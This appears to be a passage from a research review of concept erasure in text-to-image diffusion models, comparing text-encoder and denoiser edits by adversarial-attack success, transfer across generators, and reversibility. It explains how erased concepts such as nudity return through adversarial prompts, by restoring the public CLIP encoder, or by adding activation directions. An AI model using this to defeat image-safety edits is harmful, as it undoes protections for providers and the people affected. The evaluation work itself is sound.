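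However, FID tends to understate the damage from text-side edits, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a CLIP score for the denoiser version of AdvUnlearn. In the text encoder, AdvUnlearn lowers the CLIP score on COCO captions from 0.311 to 0.290, while ESD in the denoiser lowers it only to 0.302. A fairer comparison uses AdvUnlearn with a stronger preservation term. With $\gamma = 0.7$ instead of 0.3, its CLIP score is 0.300 and its attack success rate is 36.6%. This is half of ESD's rate at nearly the same CLIP score, so editing the text encoder still has an advantage, though a smaller one.

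A denoiser edit can also be robust. SalUn, which edits the denoiser, has an attack success rate of 11.3%, a CLIP score of 0.287 and an FID of 33.62. With $\gamma = 0.1$, AdvUnlearn has a similar attack success rate of 13.2% but a slightly lower CLIP score of 0.282. So although the text encoder is the better place for AdvUnlearn's own training, it is not necessarily the better place for every method.

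### Styles, objects and the number of layers

AdvUnlearn is much more robust for styles and objects than for nudity, and it does less damage.

| Concept | AdvUnlearn | ESD | CLIP score on COCO after AdvUnlearn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity | 21.1% | 73.2% | 0.290 |
| Van Gogh | 2% | 36% | 0.308 |
| Church | 6% | 60% | 0.305 |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 26% | 0.305 |
| Parachute | 14% | 58% | 0.306 |
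| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 48% | 0.307 |

UCE had an attack success rate of 96% for Van Gogh, so a closed-form edit to the denoiser can suppress a painter's name and still offer almost no resistance to adversarial prompts. These tests don't include Diff-QuickFix or ReFACT.

As with nudity, AdvUnlearn is less robust for styles and objects when an attack inserts a learned vector, which gives the attacker more freedom than ordinary text. These attacks succeed 28% of the time for Van Gogh and between 24% and 48% of the time for the objects.

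Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the encoder's layers they trained, always starting from the first. Training the first layer alone gave satisfactory robustness for styles and objects, but nudity required more than the first few layers. Robustness improved as they trained more layers, while the CLIP score fell slightly.

The choice of prompts to preserve also affects attack success, because these prompts can protect part of the concept that the edit is supposed to remove. When the preserved prompts were drawn from everyday objects in COCO, the attack success rate for nudity was 38.0%. After a language model removed prompts that might be related to nudity, the rate fell to 21.1%, while the CLIP score fell only from 0.293 to 0.290.

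This robustness takes far more computation than a closed-form edit. Training took 1,000 steps of about 79 seconds each on an A6000 GPU, or about 22 hours in total. A faster version would need about 3.4 hours, but attacks on it succeeded 28.9% of the time.

### Why the text encoder can support robustness

Farashah and colleagues give a theoretical reason for erasing a concept in the text encoder. The denoiser receives the prompt only as the encoder's vectors, so if the vectors for prompts with the concept are indistinguishable from those for prompts without it, the denoiser can't treat the two kinds of prompt differently.

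To make this precise, let $h(z)$ be the probability that the fixed denoiser draws the concept when it receives the vectors $z$. Let $R_c$ be the average of $h$ over prompts with the concept and $R_n$ the average over prompts without it. Then

$$R_c \le R_n + \tfrac12 d,$$

where $\tfrac12 d$ is the largest difference between the shares of the two kinds of prompt that any classifier in a chosen set flags. The proof uses the fact that the average of $h$ equals the integral, over thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that $h(z) > t$. If the set of classifiers includes all these thresholds, the two probabilities never differ by more than $\tfrac12 d$, and so neither do the averages.

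The bound explains why changing the encoder can be enough, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. It applies to an average over a distribution of prompts, whereas an attacker needs only one prompt that works, which may be very rare in that distribution. The bound also requires the classifiers to include thresholds on $h$, which depends on the whole denoiser. TEA trains a separate network to tell the vectors apart, and that network may miss differences the denoiser can use.

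### Why one closed-form step isn't enough

Diff-QuickFix and HiRM-S offer the cleanest comparison because both edit only the encoder's first block, and Lee and colleagues used the same nine terms and tests for both. HiRM-S had much lower attack success rates, even though it wasn't trained on adversarial prompts. Editing only the first block can therefore make a model much more robust than Diff-QuickFix does.

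This seems to conflict with the finding that AdvUnlearn needs more than the first few layers for nudity. The training targets may explain the difference. HiRM-S directly changes the encoder's final vectors at every position, while AdvUnlearn's loss depends on the denoiser's predictions and includes a term for preserving other prompts. If so, editing the first block can make nudity removal robust, but AdvUnlearn's training doesn't find the right weights when limited to the early layers.

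Diff-QuickFix has a more basic limitation, because its edit has no effect on an input perpendicular to all the edited keys. With one key for each of the nine terms, the edit acts in at most 9 of the input's 768 dimensions. Other wordings that lead to nudity can lie largely outside those dimensions, and neither Diff-QuickFix nor HiRM-S includes a step for finding them. But HiRM-S can change all the weights in the first block, and its target is at the end of the encoder, where different wordings may have more similar vectors.

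A closed-form method can include such a search, as RECE does in the denoiser. Attacks succeed far less often against RECE than against Diff-QuickFix, though RECE damages everyday images more. Running the same loop in the text encoder would test whether Diff-QuickFix's weakness comes from using a formula or from applying it only once.

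## Moving, replacing or leaving out the edited encoder

A text-side edit works only while the denoiser gets its text vectors from the edited encoder. Moving that encoder to a closely related generator can preserve most of the protection, but much less remains in a generator with a second text encoder. Putting the original encoder back undoes the edit completely, because the denoiser never changed.

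### Moving the encoder to related generators

Zhang and colleagues took the encoder that AdvUnlearn had trained to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and put it, without further training, into v1.5 and two community models derived from Stable Diffusion, DreamShaper and Protogen. The attack success rates are for UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Generator | Text encoder | Attack success rate | FID | CLIP score |
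| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1.4 | Original | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| v1.4 | AdvUnlearn | 21.1% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| v1.5 | Original | 95.7% | 16.86 | 0.311 |
| v1.5 | AdvUnlearn | 16.2% | 19.27 | 0.289 |
| DreamShaper | Original | 90.1% | 23.01 | 0.312 |
| DreamShaper | AdvUnlearn | 61.3% | 27.40 | 0.295 |
| Protogen | Original | 83.1% | 20.63 | 0.314 |
| Protogen | AdvUnlearn | 43.0% | 24.47 | 0.298 |

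The edited encoder works as well in v1.5 as in v1.4, a very similar model. It stops only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed in DreamShaper, and about half in Protogen. The side effects carry over more fully than the protection. The CLIP score falls by about 0.017 in both community models, compared with 0.021 in v1.4, and FID rises by about 4 points, compared with 2.6.

AdvUnlearn's training probably explains part of this. Its loss depends on the predictions of v1.4's denoiser, so the encoder learns to produce text vectors from which that denoiser doesn't generate nudity. A denoiser with different weights may still generate nudity from the same vectors. The community models may also have had their own fine-tuned text encoders, in which case the swap would discard that fine-tuning.

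Farashah and colleagues' argument for TEA suggests that an edit should transfer better when it makes prompts with and without the concept harder to tell apart. If the edited encoder made them truly indistinguishable, the protection would hold for any denoiser that relied on its vectors alone. Real edits only approximate this, and how much the remaining differences matter depends on the denoiser.

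Diff-QuickFix and HiRM don't use the denoiser to compute their edits, so the edits should depend less on a particular generator. Lee and colleagues tried both methods with a version of v1.5 whose denoiser had been adjusted to make more attractive images. The adjustment used LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to the existing weights. Both methods transferred well in the example images. After HiRM-R removed dogs, the model still drew cats and lakes normally, and a prompt for a dog produced the same park without the dog.

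Two denoiser edits did worse in the same examples. UCE changed the cat's pose, and MACE removed the cat along with the dog, possibly because the LoRA weights were meant to be added to the original denoiser, which UCE and MACE had changed. A text-side edit avoids this conflict. But the evidence is pictures for only two removed objects, dogs and frogs, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

In *Removing Concepts from Text-to-Image Models with Only Negative Samples*, Liu and Mu also argue for unlearning concepts in the CLIP encoder alone. Their method, Clipout, makes many copies of the encoder's vector for a concept and sets random entries in each copy to zero. It then trains the encoder to make these copies as dissimilar as possible, which destroys the vector's meaning. Clipout doesn't need a replacement concept or a list of concepts to preserve.

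Clipout was tested on people whom users had added to a model from photos. For a person added with DreamBooth, the CLIP score with the prompt for that person fell from 27.3 to 23.2, while the score for "a photo of female person" stayed at about 27. However, a face detector found no face in 94% of the images of the removed person, up from 6%. The edited model therefore often failed to draw a recognizable face, rather than drawing a different person. That may be acceptable for privacy but would be a poor result for updating a fact.

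### A generator with two text encoders

FLUX.1 dev, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, combines the CLIP text encoder from Stable Diffusion v1 with T5, a much larger language model. The two supply different information:

- CLIP supplies a single vector, from the end-of-sequence token. The denoiser combines it with the current time step and uses the result to scale and shift the activations in its blocks.
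- T5 supplies a vector for every token. The denoiser is a transformer, and its attention layers process these vectors together with the image.

The denoiser therefore receives the prompt through both CLIP and T5, and an edit to CLIP affects only the route that carries less information. If the prompt describes a naked woman, T5's vectors still contain that description, and the denoiser has learned to draw what they describe.

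Lee and colleagues put encoders edited with Diff-QuickFix and HiRM-R into FLUX.1 dev and compared them with edits to its denoiser. The table shows how many images contained nudity. Ring-16, Ring-38 and Ring-77 are the three Ring-A-Bell sets, which differ in prompt length. EraseAnything is a training method designed for this generator.

| Method | Edited part | Ring-16 | Ring-38 | Ring-77 | MMA-Diffusion | I2P |
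| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | | 88.4% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 25.4% | 4.49% |
| Diff-QuickFix | CLIP encoder | 57.9% | 51.6% | 64.2% | 12.2% | 4.44% |
| HiRM-R | CLIP encoder | 37.9% | 39.0% | 44.2% | 9.7% | 3.23% |
| UCE | Denoiser | 65.3% | 66.3% | 62.1% | 9.3% | 3.27% |
| ESD | Denoiser | 41.1% | 33.7% | 32.6% | 7.1% | 2.93% |
| EraseAnything | Denoiser | 29.5% | 24.2% | 26.3% | 6.6% | 2.64% |
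| Concept Ablation | Denoiser | 11.6% | 11.6% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.83% |

Diff-QuickFix has almost no effect on I2P's ordinary user prompts, where the difference between 4.49% and 4.44% is 2 images out of 4,703. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, it reduced the rate of nudity from 17.8% to 2.0%. It has more effect against Ring-A-Bell, but still leaves nudity in more than half of the images, compared with 4% to 6% in v1.4.

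The difference between the prompt collections may come from the kinds of prompts they contain. Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts whose CLIP vectors resemble those for nudity, and the results often make little sense. T5 may extract less information from such prompts, so the generator would depend more on CLIP, and editing CLIP would have more effect. I2P's prompts are in ordinary language, which T5 can represent well without CLIP.

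HiRM-R transfers better. Lee and colleagues say it cuts nudity by nearly half. That is fair for the adversarial prompts, where the reduction is 49% to 62%, but on I2P it is only 28%. They conclude that good transfer is an advantage of HiRM, not of CLIP edits in general.

HiRM-R's advantage over Diff-QuickFix may come from its target, which includes the end-of-sequence vector that FLUX uses. Diff-QuickFix's effect on that vector depends on everything that happens after the first layer. If the target does explain the advantage, ReFACT might also transfer fairly well, because it optimizes its new value against the same vector, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it.

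UCE, which edits the denoiser, also gives weak results. It does worse than Diff-QuickFix on two of the three Ring-A-Bell sets. Lee and colleagues used UCE's default settings, which its developers chose for generators with separate cross-attention layers. FLUX has no such layers, so other settings might work better.

Editing every encoder would close both routes. This may be why Double Projections removed objects from FLUX almost completely, if its edit covered both CLIP and T5. But it differs from Diff-QuickFix in other ways, and it was tested on objects instead of nudity.

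### Combining text-side and denoiser-side edits

Another way to handle the unedited encoder is to edit the denoiser as well. Lee and colleagues combined HiRM-R's encoder with each of three denoiser edits in FLUX and described the combined effect as synergistic.

To check this, we can calculate the rate we would expect if the two edits worked independently. HiRM-R alone reduces the Ring-16 rate from 88.4% to 37.9%, so 43% of the nude images remain. ESD alone reduces the rate to 41.1%, and 43% of that is 17.6%, the expected rate for both edits together. A measured rate below 17.6% would mean that the edits reinforce each other.

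| Prompts | Denoiser edit | Denoiser edit alone | Expected with HiRM-R | Measured with HiRM-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring-16 | ESD | 41.1% | 17.6% | 12.6% |
| Ring-16 | EraseAnything | 29.5% | 12.6% | 3.2% |
| Ring-16 | Concept Ablation | 11.6% | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | ESD | 7.1% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | EraseAnything | 6.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Concept Ablation | 3.2% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
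| I2P | ESD | 2.93% | 2.11% | 2.51% |
| I2P | EraseAnything | 2.64% | 1.90% | 1.57% |
| I2P | Concept Ablation | 1.83% | 1.32% | 1.11% |

On Ring-16, all three combinations do better than expected, and the other two Ring-A-Bell sets show the same pattern. Ring-16 has only 95 prompts, but the combination with EraseAnything still produced 3 images compared with an expected 12. On the other collections, the combinations do not consistently do better than expected. Adding HiRM-R to Concept Ablation increased the number of nude images on MMA-Diffusion from 32 to 44 out of 1,000.

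Combining the edits is still useful in most cases, and it changed the CLIP score on everyday captions, the usual measure of side effects, by at most 0.001. The synergy on Ring-A-Bell may occur because these prompts need a strong signal from both encoders. HiRM-R removes most of what CLIP supplies, and the denoiser edit weakens the response to T5.

In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the combination of HiRM-S and SPEED that damaged images of unrelated celebrities had mixed effects on nudity. Although SPEED targeted only celebrities, adding it to HiRM-S lowered the nudity rate from 3.3% to 1.7% on MMA-Diffusion and from 0.66% to 0.43% on I2P. On one Ring-A-Bell set, however, the rate rose from 0% to 2.1%.

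### Text encoders in newer generators

Most research on text-side edits uses a generator with a single CLIP encoder, but newer generators rely more on language models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses T5 and two CLIP encoders. Some generators released in 2025 don't use CLIP for text. Alibaba's Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 uses a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Both encoders are vision-language models (language models that can also process images).

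An edited CLIP encoder is useless in these last two generators, so someone would have to edit the language model itself. Gradient descent can work with mixed encoders. Farashah and colleagues report that TEA had the lowest attack success rate of the methods they compared on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

There is much less evidence for closed-form edits. Double Projections is an example only if its FLUX edit included T5. Diff-QuickFix would first need a suitable layer to edit, and causal tracing found no single causal state in DeepFloyd, which uses T5.

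ROME and MEMIT don't solve the problem without changes, even though they edit language models with the same one-way mask as CLIP. They change which words a model predicts, whereas an image generator uses the model's internal vectors. An edit could make a language model name a different president but leave its vectors similar enough that the denoiser still draws the old one. ReFACT had to replace ROME's loss for this reason, and an edit to Qwen2.5-VL would need a similar change.

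A larger encoder might make such edits more selective. Hu and colleagues found less overlap between keys in larger language models, so editing a larger model should disturb fewer unrelated prompts. It is unclear whether this advantage would carry over to images.

### Putting the original encoder back

A text-side edit leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. If someone restores the original encoder, the same prompt and starting noise produce the same image as before the edit. This is true of ReFACT, Diff-QuickFix, EMCID and every other method that edits only the encoder, however well the edit resists adversarial prompts.

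Basu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the weights could retrain the text encoder to restore a style that Diff-QuickFix removed. They also expect that an optimized prompt could still produce a removed concept, because the edit doesn't remove it from the denoiser.

Undoing the edit in Stable Diffusion v1 doesn't require retraining, because the model's original text encoder is OpenAI's unmodified CLIP encoder, which is still publicly available and can replace the edited copy. The same problem affects any generator that uses an unmodified public language model as its encoder. If a company trained its own encoder and released only the edited version, others couldn't swap the original back in, but they could still retrain the edited one.

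A hosted service is better protected because its users only send prompts and receive images, so they can't replace the encoder. The edit's strength then depends on how well it resists reworded and adversarial prompts. Users could bypass the edited encoder, however, if the service accepted model components or text vectors from them. Lee and colleagues intend HiRM for "provider- or platform-controlled deployments".

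When a model's weights are released, a text-side edit is similar to a default setting. It affects people who use the model as it comes, but it can't stop someone who wants the removed concept from getting it back. The edit can also be lost by accident, because people who run open models often download the text encoder as a separate file, and a program that loads the standard version will undo the edit without warning.

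How much this matters depends on the purpose of the edit. Hardly anyone has a reason to undo a factual update, such as a change of president, so a text-side edit is adequate for updating facts even in released weights. But some users will want to undo an edit that removes nudity or a living artist's style.

Denoiser edits can also be undone in Stable Diffusion v1.4, because its original denoiser is as public as its text encoder. But if a company edits a new model before its first release, no unedited copy of the denoiser is in circulation, while the original of a standard text encoder is already public.

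Combining the two kinds of edit limits what a user gains by restoring the encoder. FLUX with both ESD and HiRM-R has a Ring-16 rate of 12.6%. Restoring the original CLIP encoder would leave only the ESD edit. With ESD alone, the rate is 41.1%, which is still less than half of the unedited model's 88.4%.

### What the unchanged denoiser can still draw

Even with the edited encoder in place, the image doesn't depend only on the text. In a tracing experiment, Basu and colleagues replaced the caption with noise and found that restoring a single layer of the denoiser brought objects back. They conclude that a model can completely bypass the text if certain internal states are active.

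This experiment used the unedited model, but a text-side edit should make almost no difference to the result, because it leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged and noise replaces the text in the later layers anyway. Inserting the same saved activations into a model edited with Diff-QuickFix should make the object appear there too. However, the activations come from a run in which the model received the correct caption, so anyone who can obtain them already has a model that draws the concept. The experiment is therefore more informative about where the ability remains than about how users might get around an edit.

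*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edit can make a concept disappear. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from the concept when a prompt names it, but may leave its knowledge of the concept intact. Destruction-based removal makes the model less likely to generate the concept under any conditions.

By this definition, a text-side edit is a pure case of avoidance, since it changes only the guidance that the denoiser receives. Lu and colleagues didn't test one. Their seven methods all change the denoiser. Four are UCE, RECE and two versions of ESD, one for the cross-attention layers and one for the rest of the denoiser. The other three work as follows:

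- Gradient ascent trains the denoiser to make the concept less likely.
- Task Vector first trains the denoiser to draw the concept more often, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against them.

### Unfinished images and extra noise

Two of their tests are especially relevant to a text-side edit. In diffusion completion, the unedited model performs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finishes the image. In noise-based probing, the edited model generates the whole image, but the test adds random noise after each step:

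$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = (\tilde{x}_t - \alpha\epsilon_D) + \eta\epsilon.$$

Here $\alpha\epsilon_D$ is the noise that the model removes, $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\eta$ sets its strength. With the extra noise, the process can reach a wider range of images. Lu and colleagues repeat the process several times and keep the image that best matches the erased concept.

Lee and colleagues later ran both tests on HiRM-S and compared the results with those of Lu and colleagues. The first two columns of results show how often a classifier recognized the erased concept, so lower is better. The last column shows how often it recognized other concepts.

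| Method | Completion after 5 steps | Extra noise | Other concepts recognized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD, cross-attention | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD, other layers | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| HiRM-S (text encoder) | 9.4% | 7.0% | 81.1% |

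HiRM-S resists both tests much better than UCE or ESD, and its results are closer to those of the three methods that Lu and colleagues associate with destruction. But HiRM-S doesn't change the denoiser, so it can't have destroyed any knowledge there. A low recovery rate in these tests therefore doesn't show that a method has removed a concept. It may show only that the edited guidance is strong enough to overcome a few noisy steps.

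This makes sense because the image is still mostly noise after 5 steps, and the edited encoder guides the remaining 45. Its vectors point consistently toward the replacement concept. With extra noise, the encoder guides every step, so the process can vary more but is still not guided toward the erased concept.

A text-side edit should be less effective when it starts from a more finished image, because the denoiser depends less on the text to complete an object that is already clearer. When the unedited model performed 10 steps instead of 5, recovery rose from 42.7% to 62.1% for UCE and from 3.2% to 21.2% for STEREO. Lee and colleagues report HiRM-S only for 5 steps.

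A smaller weakness of the comparison is that the two groups' test conditions may have differed slightly. HiRM-S's 81.1% for other concepts is higher than the 78.0% that Lu and colleagues measured for the unedited model on the same 13 concepts, and an edit is unlikely to improve how the model draws other things.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what a model draws in place of the erased concept. They expected destruction to produce a consistent alternative, such as the same neighboring concept each time, and avoidance to produce more varied images. But they note that avoidance can also produce consistent alternatives. Diff-QuickFix, for example, can map the Eiffel Tower to the Taj Mahal, which produces the same replacement every time.

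In another test, the edited models filled in a missing part of a picture of the erased concept, as the inpainting feature of many image editors does with a user's picture. The average CLIP score for the filled area was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. A text-side edit might do badly here because the rest of the picture contains clues to what is missing, which the denoiser can use. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report this test for a text-side edit.

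Running all of these tests on Diff-QuickFix and ReFACT would be useful. HiRM-S resists adversarial prompts much better than Diff-QuickFix, so closed-form edits may do worse than the HiRM-S results suggest.

### Adding a concept inside the denoiser

In November 2026, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, examined erased models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their audit works as follows:

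1. They run the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog".
2. They train autoencoders on the original model's activations and look for features that respond to the concept in the original model but respond less after the edit.
3. They combine 30 such features, 10 at each of three places in the denoiser, into fixed directions.
4. They add these directions to the edited model's activations at every denoising step and check whether the concept returns in new scenes.

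At each place, the activation $h$ becomes $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the fixed direction and $\alpha$ is its strength. The weights and the prompt stay the same. The control adds a direction built from random features.

The audit covered six methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough suitable images to audit, and the removed concept returned in 40 of those. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 cases, but styles and copyrighted characters or logos returned in only 14 of 39. After UCE was used to remove the concept "cat", a detector found a cat in 76% of images with the chosen features and in none with the random features.

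The total of 40 is somewhat generous because Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing where to add the directions and counted a success under either rule, using the same test images. One rule alone succeeded in 22 cases and the other in 37. When they repeated the cat test on new images with all settings fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 images. It found none in 48 with the random features, but the difference was smaller than the margin they had required for a recovery.

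Failure to recover a style isn't good evidence that an edit removed it, because another method may still recover it. Using selected features, Shi and colleagues mostly failed to bring back the brushwork typical of Van Gogh and Monet. When they instead added the average difference between activations with and without the concept, without selecting features, they recovered styles more often, including this brushwork.

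Success is also hard to interpret, because the added direction comes from the original model and carries information about the concept. The direction can make the concept appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The audit therefore doesn't show how much of the concept the edited model retained and how much the direction supplied.

The main audit doesn't directly test text-side edits, because all six of its edits changed only the denoiser. But its prompts that omit the concept test a similar case. After a successful text-side edit, the denoiser receives vectors that no longer describe the concept, much as if the prompt had omitted it, and the denoiser's own weights are unchanged. Adding the direction should therefore bring the concept back at least as easily as in an edited denoiser.

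Shi and colleagues also ran a small test on FLUX.1 schnell, a faster version of FLUX, after using Double Projections to remove English springer spaniels. If they edited the encoders' embedding layers, as the method's developers did, this is the audit's only text-side edit. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 images with the chosen features and in 8 of 48 with random ones, a difference too small to be informative.
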